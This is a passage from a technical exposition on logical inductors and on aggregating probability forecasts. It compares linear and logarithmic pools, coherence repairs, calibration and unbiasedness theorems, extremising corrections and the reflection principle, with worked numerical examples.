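The traders for the first two conditions work like those that exploit a frozen pool. Each day, one buys a share of an underpriced theorem, and the other sells a share of an overpriced refutable sentence. Here they must first wait until the price is close to its limit and the database has settled the sentence. They don't have to work out when that is, because some suitable starting day exists and one of the infinitely many possible traders has that day written into its program.

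The trader for the third condition uses arbitrage, profiting from prices that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose $\phi$ costs 30 cents, $\psi$ costs 40 cents and "$\phi$ or $\psi$" costs 60 cents. The trader buys one share of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" and sells one share each of $\phi$ and $\psi$, which leaves it 10 cents ahead. Once the database rules out $\phi$ and $\psi$ both being true, the share it bought is worth the same as the two it sold combined in every plausible world. It can repeat the trade daily without ever learning whether $\phi$ or $\psi$ is true.

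This third condition matters most for sentences that the theory leaves open. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 at first and change it to 1 when a proof appears. In the limit, it would give 1 to exactly the theorems. But if $\phi$ is undecidable, $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" both stay at 0 forever, so a trader can get a share of each for free, and the two shares together are worth a dollar whichever sentence is true. A logical inductor's limiting prices must be consistent with one another even for undecidable sentences. For example, if $\phi$ provably implies $\psi$, then $\psi$ ends up at least as probable as $\phi$. The limit is a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to decide every sentence the theory leaves open.

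No program can compute, for every sentence $\phi$ and margin $\varepsilon > 0$, a day after which the price of $\phi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\phi$ is a theorem. If one could, we could decide whether $\phi$ is a theorem by running two searches at the same time, one for a proof of $\phi$ and one for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day after the computed one on which the price is at most $1-\varepsilon$. If $\phi$ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

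### Fitting together before the proof arrives

Coherence in the limit does not constrain prices on any particular day. A market could price "the program returns 0 on input 7" and "the program returns 1 on input 7" at \$1 each until the program finished, and then correct itself. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical inductors over it is how quickly they learn patterns.

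The running example is a program, `prg`, that always returns 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run. The theory cannot prove that `prg` returns one of these values on every input, but it can prove this for each input separately, by tracing the program's run to the end. So for each $n$, exactly one of the sentences "`prg` returns 0 on input $n$", "`prg` returns 1 on input $n$" and "`prg` returns 2 on input $n$" is true, but the proof that one of them is true may come long after day $n$.

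By the theorem on exclusive and exhaustive sentences, the sum of an inductor's prices for the $n$-th triple on day $n$ tends to 1. Suppose the three prices were 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for \$1.20 and wait for the program to finish. It would then owe exactly \$1, whatever the answer. If gaps of 20 cents kept appearing, the trader could make this profit infinitely often, waiting for each triple to be resolved before betting on another. The gaps must therefore shrink towards zero.

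The same holds for any fixed number of sentences in a group, and for more than sums to 1. In general, let $A_n$ be a combination such as $c+\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_k\phi_k$, where an efficient program writes down the $n$-th combination and the coefficients have a bounded total size. Its value in a world is the number one gets by putting 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one. Its value at the market's prices comes from putting in the prices instead. The affine coherence theorem includes the inequalities

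$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{W} W(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,P_\infty(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,P_n(A_n),$$

where $W$ ranges over the worlds consistent with the whole theory and liminf is the lowest level that a sequence keeps coming back to in the long run. If the theory guarantees that every $A_n$ is worth at least $b$, then the prices on day $n$ also value it at $b$ or more, with an error that vanishes. A matching statement holds for upper bounds.

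Suppose that in each of a series of groups of seven sentences, exactly three are true, and nobody can tell which three. The sum of an inductor's prices for the $n$-th group on day $n$ will tend to 3. Individual prices can still move as evidence comes in, but a rise in one has to come with a fall in another. Similarly, if an error in some helper program always makes `prg` return 0, the price of "`prg` returns 0" will come to stay at least as high as the price of "the error occurs".

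In the simplest case each group is a single theorem, and the inductor's price for the $n$-th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures, which often came without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one long before he could prove it.

None of this gives the right answer for each triple in advance. For example, prices of 1/3 each satisfy the constraint exactly but don't indicate what `prg` will return.

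### Why averaging keeps coherence

The set of coherent probability functions is convex, so any weighted average of its members is also coherent. This follows from Gaifman's three conditions. If every expert assigns a theorem probability 1, so does their average, and likewise with 0 for a refutable sentence. If every expert's probabilities for two exclusive sentences add up correctly, so do the averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A linear pool of coherent experts is therefore coherent, whatever the weights. Over arithmetic, however, no program can compute such experts' probabilities if they never change, so the experts can be coherent only in the limit.

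The finite-time constraints carry over for the same reason. The pool's value for a combination $A_n$ is the weighted average of the experts' values, so a linear pool learns any linear relation that all its weighted experts learn. If one of them satisfies the relation only after each program finishes, the pool can keep violating it on new programs indefinitely. Suppose experts with 90% of the weight always price the `prg` triples so that they sum to 1, while the last expert gives every answer 0.2 until the program finishes. Until then, the pool's three prices sum to $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.6=0.96$. A trader can buy one share of each answer for 96 cents, collect \$1 when the program finishes, and repeat this with a later triple.

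A linear pool can be more coherent than its experts because their violations of additivity can cancel. If one expert gives both $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" a probability of 0.6 and another gives both 0.4, their equally weighted average gives both 0.5, which is coherent although neither expert is. Errors on theorems cannot cancel, because no expert can give a theorem a probability above 1 to make up for another's shortfall. The average therefore reaches 1 only if every expert with positive weight gives the theorem 1.

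A diagram in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows when a linear pool of two people's beliefs is coherent. It plots a person's probability for a claim on one axis and for its negation on the other. Coherent pairs of probabilities lie on the diagonal line where the two sum to 1, and the linear pools of two people lie on the straight line segment between them. If both people are on the diagonal, so are all their pools. If they are on opposite sides of it, the segment crosses it at one point, so exactly one choice of weights gives a coherent pool. If they are on the same side, no choice of weights does.

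Pettigrew's example is of the last kind. Two epidemiologists, Amira and Benito, consider whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019. Amira gives this 0.5 and its negation 0.1, while Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Amira's numbers sum to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8, so every linear pool of the two sums to between 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the pool gives the proposition 0.32 and its negation 0.40. Pettigrew writes that the pool of incoherent people is "typically", though not always, incoherent.

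Cancellation is unreliable when the weights are fixed. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, moving the weights from 50/50 to 51/49 makes the pooled prices sum to 1.004, and a trader can collect the extra 0.4 cents every day. The same weights would also have to cancel the errors for every other pair of sentences.

### Why multiplying loses it

Logarithmic pools can turn coherent experts into an incoherent pool, but unlike linear pools, they need only one expert who accepts proofs to price a proven theorem at \$1. Suppose one expert gives every theorem probability 1 as soon as it enters the database, and another gives every sentence 0.5 forever. With equal weights, the linear pool prices a proven theorem at 75 cents permanently. In a logarithmic pool, the first expert's infinite odds make the pooled odds infinite and the price \$1. This holds for any positive weight on that expert, as long as nobody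 else gives the theorem 0. Under the same conditions, an expert who is certain of a false sentence also drives its price to \$1.

The advantage is smaller if the good expert only approaches certainty. The pool's price still tends to 1 in this example, but a low weight can greatly slow its rise. An expert with 1% of the weight must give the theorem odds of about $10^{95}$ to 1 before the pool's price for it reaches 90 cents.

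The failure is the one in the rain example, where the sentence-wise numbers summed to about 0.98. The gap is larger when two coherent experts with equal weights disagree more sharply about three exclusive sentences, one of which must be true:

| | First | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Expert 2 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Linear pool | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
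| Sentence-wise logarithmic pool | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Joint logarithmic pool | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 | 1.000 |

For the first sentence, the experts' odds are 4 and 1/9. Their geometric mean is 2/3, or a probability of 0.4. The pool's prices for the three sentences sum to 0.9, so a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure of \$1. If the experts' probabilities don't change, the trader can repeat this every day. Choosing another nonlinear formula wouldn't fix this, since linear pools are the only rules that work sentence by sentence, respect unanimity and always keep coherent experts coherent.

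The sentence-wise pool is coherent on a single sentence and its negation. Negating a sentence inverts everyone's odds, which inverts the pooled odds, so the two prices sum to 1. Someone who tested the pool only on yes-or-no questions would therefore miss the problem.

The joint pool avoids the arbitrage by rescaling, but its prices depend on how finely the possibilities are divided, as Elkin and Pettigrew noted. Suppose the third sentence can come true in two ways, to which the first expert gives 0.08 and 0.02 and the second gives 0.02 and 0.08. Each expert still gives the third sentence 0.10 in total, but the pool's price for it falls from 0.150 to 0.124 if the pool treats the two ways as separate possibilities.

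A weather forecaster can choose a sensible way to divide the possibilities and keep using it. Arithmetic has no finest finite division, and a joint pool that considers more sentences each day keeps dividing the possibilities further. Its prices may then never converge, even if the experts are coherent and never change their probabilities.

To see this, take a sentence $\phi$ and a list $c_1,c_2,c_3,\dots$ about which the theory has no axioms, and two equally weighted experts who both give $\phi$ an even chance. If $\phi$ is true, they disagree about the odd-numbered $c$'s, to each of which one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, and regard the even-numbered ones as fair coins. If $\phi$ is false, they disagree in the same way about the even-numbered $c$'s and regard the odd-numbered ones as fair coins. (They treat the $c$'s as independent of one another once the truth of $\phi$ is given.)

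Each disagreement between the experts multiplies the total weight of the possibilities on its side ($\phi$ true or $\phi$ false) by $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.6$, while agreement leaves the total unchanged. When the pool covers $\phi$ and $c_1$, the true side has 0.6 times the weight of the false side, so the price of $\phi$ is $0.6/1.6=0.375$. Adding $c_2$ multiplies the false side's weight by 0.6 as well, which returns the price to 0.5. Adding $c_3$ lowers it to 0.375 again, and the price keeps alternating between these two values forever. A trader who buys at 0.375 and sells at 0.5 gains 12.5 cents per cycle, even though both experts always give $\phi$ a probability of 0.5.

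### Repairing incoherent numbers

Statisticians and philosophers have long known that real experts are incoherent, and they have proposed ways to correct for this. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, point out that linear averaging requires experts to give coherent forecasts and answer every question, but people often do neither.

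The standard repair replaces an incoherent set of numbers with the nearest coherent one. The result depends on how one measures distance. Pettigrew concentrates on two measures. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the changes, and minimising it adds the same amount to every probability in a list of exclusive and exhaustive claims. Generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, multiplies every probability by the same factor. Applied to the flu experts, the two repairs give these probabilities for a pandemic in 2019 and for its negation:

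| | Original | Repaired by adding | Repaired by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| Benito | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.75 |

There is a good argument for making some such repair. For a broad family of distance measures that includes both of these, the nearest coherent numbers are closer to the truth than the originals in every possible world. Repairing by adding, which requires no knowledge of influenza, reduces Amira's squared distance from the truth from 0.26 to 0.18 if the pandemic comes in 2019, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it doesn't.

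Pettigrew's main results compare repairing the experts' numbers before pooling with repairing the pool afterwards. With linear pooling and repair by adding, the order makes no difference: if Amira has a weight of 0.4 and Benito 0.6, both routes give the pandemic a probability of 0.46. With linear pooling and repair by multiplying, repairing first gives 0.483 and pooling first gives 0.444. The order also makes no difference for the joint logarithmic pool with repair by multiplying. That pool's rescaling step is itself repair by multiplying, so the pool returns coherent numbers for a list of exclusive and exhaustive claims even when the experts' numbers are incoherent.

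Other proposals handle abstention and differences in reliability. Predd and colleagues explored a technique that looks for the single coherent forecast closest, on average, to the experts' answers. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* gives more weight to more trustworthy forecasts, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* weights forecasters by their incoherence instead of fixing the weights in advance. Abstention remains a difficult problem. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) examines four proposals for pooling the opinions of people who have considered different claims and argues that none works.

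All of these repairs take the logical relations between the claims as given. Finding the nearest coherent numbers requires knowing which combinations of claims can be true together. This is easy to know for "pandemic" and "no pandemic", but for claims about arithmetic, the reasoner is uncertain about which combinations are possible.

One could still run a repair every day, using only the relations the database has established so far. Suppose the experts give each of the three possible outputs of `prg` on some input a probability of 0.2. A short proof shows that no two of them can be true together. A sum of 0.6 is consistent with that, so the repair doesn't change the numbers. The database rules out every other output only when the program finishes. Long before then, a logical inductor will have learned from earlier inputs to make the prices sum to about 1. For a fixed finite list of sentences,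 the daily repair does eventually produce coherent numbers, but it can use each relation only after the prover has established it.

### Universal claims

An inductor's limiting prices lack one attractive property. Gaifman proposed that someone who sees more and more instances of a true claim of the form "for every $x$, $x$ has property $F$" should become certain of it in the limit. The proposal covers claims whose instances a program can check one at a time, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

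A logical inductor's prices can tend to 1 on every instance of a general claim without tending to 1 on the claim itself. Take the claim that no number encodes a proof of "0=1" from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, they prove this for each number separately, so the price of every instance tends to 1. But the general claim is equivalent to the consistency of the axioms, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows they cannot prove. Non-dogmatism therefore keeps its limiting price below 1.

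The plausible worlds include some in which the claim is false, and no proof ever rules them out. The trader used to prove non-dogmatism needs nothing more, so the same test that makes an inductor's prices converge also prevents the inductor from becoming certain that the claim is true. This may seem a fault to someone who thinks of the claim as being about the ordinary counting numbers, since none of them is a counterexample.

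Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up Gaifman's property to get other things they wanted. They note that no computable procedure for refining beliefs can have it and also be coherent in the limit. One way to show this is to apply the argument about frozen priors to a computer with an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. The computer could calculate the limiting probabilities as accurately as it liked, by using the oracle to check whether the daily prices would ever move by more than a given amount again. It could then use those probabilities to settle every sentence one by one, as in the proof by Mercier and colleagues. If every true universal claim had probability 1, the result would be a complete and consistent theory that extended Peano arithmetic and contained all those claims. But a version of the inseparability argument shows that even a computer with this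 oracle cannot produce such a theory.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a sharper result in 2013, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in *New report* (2014). It concerns claims of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that…", such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. They show that if a computable process has some plausible coherence properties and its probabilities for true universal claims converge to 1, then it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true claims of the "for every… there is…" kind.

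The same restriction applies to pools. It is easy to program an expert who believes every universal claim until a counterexample appears, and a pool that gives this expert all the weight will become certain of every true one. But if a pool with computable daily prices becomes certain of every true universal claim, its limiting prices for the remaining sentences can't be coherent, whatever the weights or pooling formula.

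## Calibration and predictable bias

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which they assign 80% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other percentage. Coherence doesn't require calibration. Someone who gives each of the three possible outputs of `prg` a probability of 1/3 is coherent even if the program returns 0 nine times out of ten.

Logical inductors are calibrated in the long run, although the guarantee has several conditions. Linear pools tend to be miscalibrated even when every expert in the pool is calibrated.

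### What an inductor guarantees

The guarantees apply to any sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that an efficient program can write down, provided the theory proves or refutes each one. They concern the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$, which may be long before $\phi_n$ is proved or refuted.

The recurring calibration theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues starts with a range of prices, such as 79 to 81 cents. Suppose an inductor's price falls well inside this range infinitely often, and somebody keeps a running record of what fraction of those sentences are true. If the fraction converges, it converges to a value between 0.79 and 0.81. If it never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. (Sentences priced near the edges of the range count only partially, because a sharp cut-off would break the rule that traders act continuously.)

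Calibration alone is easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can compensate by also giving 80% to statements they are sure are true. In the extreme case, where half the sentences are obviously true and half are obviously false, a reasoner who gives every sentence a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated.

The recurring unbiasedness theorem deals with this by letting somebody choose which sentences to check. They give each sentence $\phi_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity, and an efficient program must be able to compute them, using the prices so far if it likes, as long as the weights vary continuously with those prices. The bias after $n$ days is the weighted average gap between price and truth:

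$$\text{Bias}_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\phi_i)-T(\phi_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i},$$

where $T(\phi_i)$ is 1 if $\phi_i$ is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. For a logical inductor, if the bias converges, it converges to 0, and otherwise it still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The reasoner who prices everything at 50 cents fails this test, because selecting only the obviously true sentences gives a bias of −0.5.

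To prove the theorem, suppose the bias eventually stayed below some negative number. The selected sentences would then be priced too low on average. A trader could start on some late day, buy a small fraction of a share in each selected sentence, and stop after buying one share in total. Once the proofs arrived, it would have made at least a fixed profit. It could repeat this forever, starting a new round whenever earlier ones paid out, and so exploit the market. The same argument with selling in place of buying shows that the bias can't stay above a positive number. Each new sentence moves the average by less and less, so the bias also can't keep jumping over 0 without passing close to it.

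### Why some guarantees promise so little

The guarantee is only that the bias keeps returning to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with a sequence of sentences they call `clusters`, which is divided into blocks. The first block has 1 sentence, the second has 10, the third has 100, and so on. All the sentences in each block are equivalent to the same claim, that a certain digit of π is even. The digit's position comes from the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit for blocks after the first few.

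A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But suppose the block of 1,000 turns out true. At the end of that block, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences so far are true, or 90%. If the block of 10,000 then turns out false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or 10%. The fraction keeps swinging like this forever, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated except when the fraction passes through 50%, even though its probabilities are sensible. A theorem that promised convergence here would require an inductor to predict the digits.

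Garrabrant and colleagues reject correcting for such correlations by checking probabilities conditional on how the earlier sentences turned out. They argue that the first $n-1$ sentences can turn out in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so the small errors in all those conditional probabilities would add up to a useless estimate.

Spacing out the sentences to be checked gives a stronger guarantee. By the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback, the bias converges to 0 if a program can work out whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. (Formally, if the selected days are among $f(1)<f(2)<\dots$, the time needed to settle $\phi_{f(n)}$ must be at most proportional to $f(n+1)$.) With `clusters`, this means checking one sentence, waiting until somebody has computed its digit, then checking another from a much later block, so that a long run of equivalent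 sentences no longer counts as thousands of separate mistakes.

### Learning frequencies

These theorems limit average errors, but individual prices can still be wrong if their errors cancel out. A stronger result holds for sequences that look random. A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if, in the long run, a fraction $p$ of its sentences is true, both overall and in every selection that an efficient program can make using weights of the kind described above. For such a sequence, the inductor's price for the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ tends to $p$.

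The standard example is a sequence of claims that a very late digit of π is a 7, with the Ackermann function again choosing the positions. If no efficient selection rule can find a part of the sequence with more or fewer 7s than usual, an inductor learns to price each claim at about 10 cents. Each price later moves to \$0 or \$1 as proofs arrive. The 10-cent price is conditional because nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense.

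Suppose the inductor kept pricing these claims at 7 cents. A trader could buy shares in them, and since about 10% of those shares would pay \$1, it would gain about 3 cents per share on average. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one unconfirmed share in total. It confirms outcomes by running a slow check on the database for a limited number of steps each day, so it may confirm a result late but never incorrectly.

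The earlier result about sequences of theorems is a special case. If a sequence contains only theorems, the frequency of true sentences in every selection is 1, so the price tends to \$1.

The basic theorem doesn't cover `clusters`, because its frequency never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version that considers only selections spread thinly over time, with a fixed limit on the total weight between any day $n$ and a much later day $f(n)$. It implies that an inductor prices the `clusters` sentences at about 50 cents, again assuming that the digits are unpredictable. It also lets the correct probability vary from one sentence to the next.

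### Two calibrated experts in an uncalibrated pool

In a hypothetical sequence, each sentence has a label, "high" or "low", that an efficient program can read. The two labels are equally common, and 90% of the "high" sentences and 10% of the "low" ones are true. Apart from the labels, the truth values look random.

Two experts take turns reading the labels. The first reads them on odd-numbered days and the second on even-numbered days. Whoever reads the label gives the sentence 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, and the other expert gives it 0.5. Both are calibrated: 90% of the sentences to which either gives 0.9 are true, as are 10% of those given 0.1 and half of those given 0.5. With equal weights, the pools do the following:

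| Label | Informed expert | Other expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Both pools are underconfident, meaning their probabilities are too close to 0.5. A trader can profit from this without reading the labels by buying a share when the price is above 50 cents and selling one when it is below 50 cents. Against the linear pool, it buys shares worth 90 cents on average for 70 cents and sells shares worth 10 cents on average for 30 cents, so it gains an average of 20 cents per share. Against the logarithmic pool, it gains an average of 15 cents. Because its orders can vary continuously with the price and it can limit its risk by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading again, the trader exploits both pools.

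A logical inductor would learn to price "high" sentences at about 90 cents and "low" ones at about 10 cents.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the first expert has 80% of the weight, the linear pool prices "high" sentences at 82 cents on odd days and 58 cents on even days, which is too low on both. Giving the first expert all the weight makes the pool calibrated but leaves a predictable bias. The pool prices every sentence at 50 cents on even days, when that expert doesn't read the labels, so a trader that reads them gains 40 cents per share.

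The example still works if both experts change their probability to 0 or 1 as soon as a proof arrives, because by then the trader has already bought or sold at the earlier price. Even an average of logical inductors can be exploitable.

### The general theorem

The linear pool's failure extends beyond this example. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two experts with positive weight sometimes disagree. This holds whether or not the experts' evidence is independent.

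The reason takes only a little algebra. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let $p_i$ be expert $i$'s probability, and let $p=\sum_i w_ip_i$ be the pool's. Write $E$ for an average over all the forecasts. If expert $i$ is calibrated, then $Y$ averages $p_i$ whenever the expert says $p_i$, so $E[p_iY]=E[p_i^2]$. Taking the weighted sum over the experts gives $E[pY]=\sum_i w_iE[p_i^2]$, and therefore

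$$E[p(Y-p)]=\sum_i w_iE[p_i^2]-E[p^2]=\sum_i w_i\,E[(p_i-p)^2].$$

If the pool were calibrated, the left-hand side would be 0. The right-hand side is the experts' average disagreement with the pool, which is positive unless they always agree. Since the pool's errors average 0 overall, a positive value means events happen more often than the pool's probability implies when that probability is high and less often when it is low. In the example, both experts are always 0.2 away from the pool, so both sides equal 0.04.

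Statisticians usually state this theorem for random events. The same algebra works for a sequence of mathematical sentences if the long-run frequencies exist and replace the averages.

More disagreement makes the pool more underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the size of the effect as twice the expected disagreement, for a family of scoring rules. Under squared error, a forecaster who says $p$ should expect an average error of $p(1-p)$. The two experts in the example expect 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The pool's forecast of 0.7 implies an average error of 0.21, but the actual average is 0.13 because 90% of the "high" sentences are true. Disagreement raises the pool's implied error by 0.04 and lowers its actual error by the same amount, so averaging improves accuracy here but worsens calibration.

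Forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's rainfall, have the same problem. *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) shows that a linear combination of well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. Averaging the experts' quantiles (such as their medians) instead of their probabilities makes the combined forecast more confident. But *A Kernel Score Perspective* proves that, under fairly general conditions, this forecast isn't calibrated either.

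### Pushing the pool towards 0 and 1

One remedy for an underconfident pool is to move its probabilities away from 0.5, which forecasters call *extremising*. One method raises the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1. In the example, the logarithmic pool's odds for "high" sentences are 3 to 1. Squaring them gives 9 to 1, or the correct probability of 0.9.

Ranjan and Gneiting propose a correction for linear pools, the *beta-transformed linear pool*. It applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, with adjustable parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the pooled probability. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the probability unchanged. Setting both to 5 turns 0.70 into about 0.90 and 0.30 into about 0.10, so this correction also works in the example.

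The right correction depends on why the experts say what they say, as four variations on the example show. The pools use equal weights, and the extremised pool squares the logarithmic pool's odds:

| Situation | Experts say | Fraction true | Linear pool | Extremised pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns reading the label | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| They both read the same label | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
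| They read separate, independent labels | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| They take turns, but the label is less reliable than they think | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The experts are calibrated in every row but the last. When they both read the same label, the second opinion adds no information. When they read independent labels, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. The experts' numbers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those numbers gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Therefore, no fixed pooling formula, linear or otherwise, can turn calibrated experts' forecasts into a calibrated pooled forecast in all circumstances.

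Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, works out the right amount of extremising under some simplifying assumptions. The experts are calibrated and equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, and the logarithms of their odds follow normal distributions. If the event has an even chance before anyone consults the experts, one should raise the pooled odds of $N$ experts to the power

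$$a=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

For two experts, this is 2 if their forecasts are independent given the outcome and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident experts say 70% and 80%. The combined probability should be 76% if their correlation is 0.95 and 88% if it is 0.

Kahn also tested several rules on simulated forecasts by up to ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the best method when they were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. Simple averages did much worse than the best method at low correlations and about as well at a correlation of 0.5. The simulations followed his model's assumptions, so they show how much the wrong degree of extremising lowers scores, but not how correlated real experts are.

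### Why a fitted correction is no longer fixed

Anyone who doesn't know how the experts' evidence overlaps must estimate the correction from past results. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the beta-transformed pool's two parameters and its weights must come from training data. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* describes a study of the geometric mean of forecasters' odds, extremised by a fitted factor. The best factor was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Raising the odds to these two powers changes a pooled probability of 0.75 to 0.78 and 0.99, respectively.

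Even the best choice of two parameters may not make the pool calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that the beta-transformed pool is "flexibly dispersive", meaning roughly that some choice of parameters corrects forecasts that are too spread out or too narrow. The 2025 meteorology paper infers that the combined forecast will be calibrated. This seems too strong, since *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) points out that the property concerns only a variance and that full calibration requires a richer family of curves. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022) applies one such richer method, a mixture of several beta curves, to real forecasts from 27 American flu models, alongside the single curve and the ordinary linear pool.

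Fitting the correction only once still produces a fixed formula, which can stop working if the experts change. For example, two experts might take turns reading the labels for a million days, which makes squaring the odds look right, and then both start reading the same label every day. From then on, the pool would price "high" sentences at about 99 cents, though only 90% of them are true. A trader that sold one share at a time would gain about 9 cents per share on average, forever.

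Refitting the correction as results come in could prevent this. But the pool's probabilities would then depend on how earlier sentences turned out, so two pools with the same experts, weights and current opinions could give different probabilities. A pool with fixed weights and a fixed formula can't learn from past results in this way.

### Simple averages on real questions

An inductor's calibration guarantee does not cover any finite list of questions, because its prices on finitely many days can be anything. Averaging has a fairly good record in practice, which is what matters for a panel asked to forecast a hundred events.

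One reason is that real experts are often overconfident. In the last row of the table above, the informed expert says 0.9 when only 70% of the sentences are true. The linear pool's underconfidence exactly cancels this mistake, and extremising would bring it back. Hora found the same effect in a large risk study, where an equally weighted average was better calibrated than the individual experts. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that linear pooling can help when individual forecasts are overconfident, although the pool may become underconfident as the forecasts grow more diverse.

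Simple averages also have no parameters to get wrong. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, quote Winkler and Poses's 1993 judgement that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more complex methods. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, agree that linear pools frequently beat more sophisticated methods, which often overfit the data. But they also cite evidence that logarithmic pools often beat linear ones, and think forecasters have somewhat overlooked logarithmic pools. If a well-informed weather model gives a hurricane a 0.1% chance of hitting a city and a poorly informed one gives it 20%, the linear pool returns about 10%, while the logarithmic pool returns about 1.6%, which is closer to the better model's forecast.

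In a larger comparison, *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of methods on three sets of real forecasts. Most of the methods were linear pools, or weighted averages, that gave more weight to people with some sign of good judgement, such as better reasoning, more relevant knowledge or a willingness to change their minds. A majority of the methods outperformed both the simple average and the median. However, most had very similar scores for accuracy, calibration and informativeness, so the choice of weights usually made little difference. Because most of the methods were weighted averages, the study is better evidence on how to choose weights than on whether to average at all.

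Past accuracy would be a more direct basis for weights, but it is hard to measure for yes-or-no events. Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for weighting experts by past performance comes from forecasts of quantities. Reliably measuring performance on event probabilities takes many more questions with known answers, and many panels never answer enough of them.

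## Trust in one's own future beliefs

Calibration compares a forecaster's prices today with the truth, but one can also compare them with the same forecaster's prices tomorrow. If a forecaster gives a sentence a probability of 74% today and is certain to give it 50% tomorrow, others can profit from the change before anyone learns whether the sentence is true.

Philosophers call the principle that rules this out *reflection*. In its simplest form, it requires today's probability to equal today's expectation of tomorrow's probability. Bas van Fraassen (1995) defends the principle, which he introduced in an earlier paper, "Belief and the Will". His original version is conditional. It requires today's probability for a claim, given that tomorrow's probability for it will be $p$, to be $p$.

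Logical inductors satisfy a form of reflection in the limit, but a linear pool can violate it every time, even if each of its experts satisfies it perfectly.

### Why a Bayesian satisfies reflection

Suppose a detective gives Miss Scarlet's guilt a probability of 0.6. Tomorrow a laboratory will report whether her fingerprints are on the candlestick, and the detective also gives a match a probability of 0.6. A match would raise the probability of guilt to 0.9, and any other result would lower it to 0.15. The detective's expected probability of guilt tomorrow is therefore $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.15=0.6$, the same as today's.

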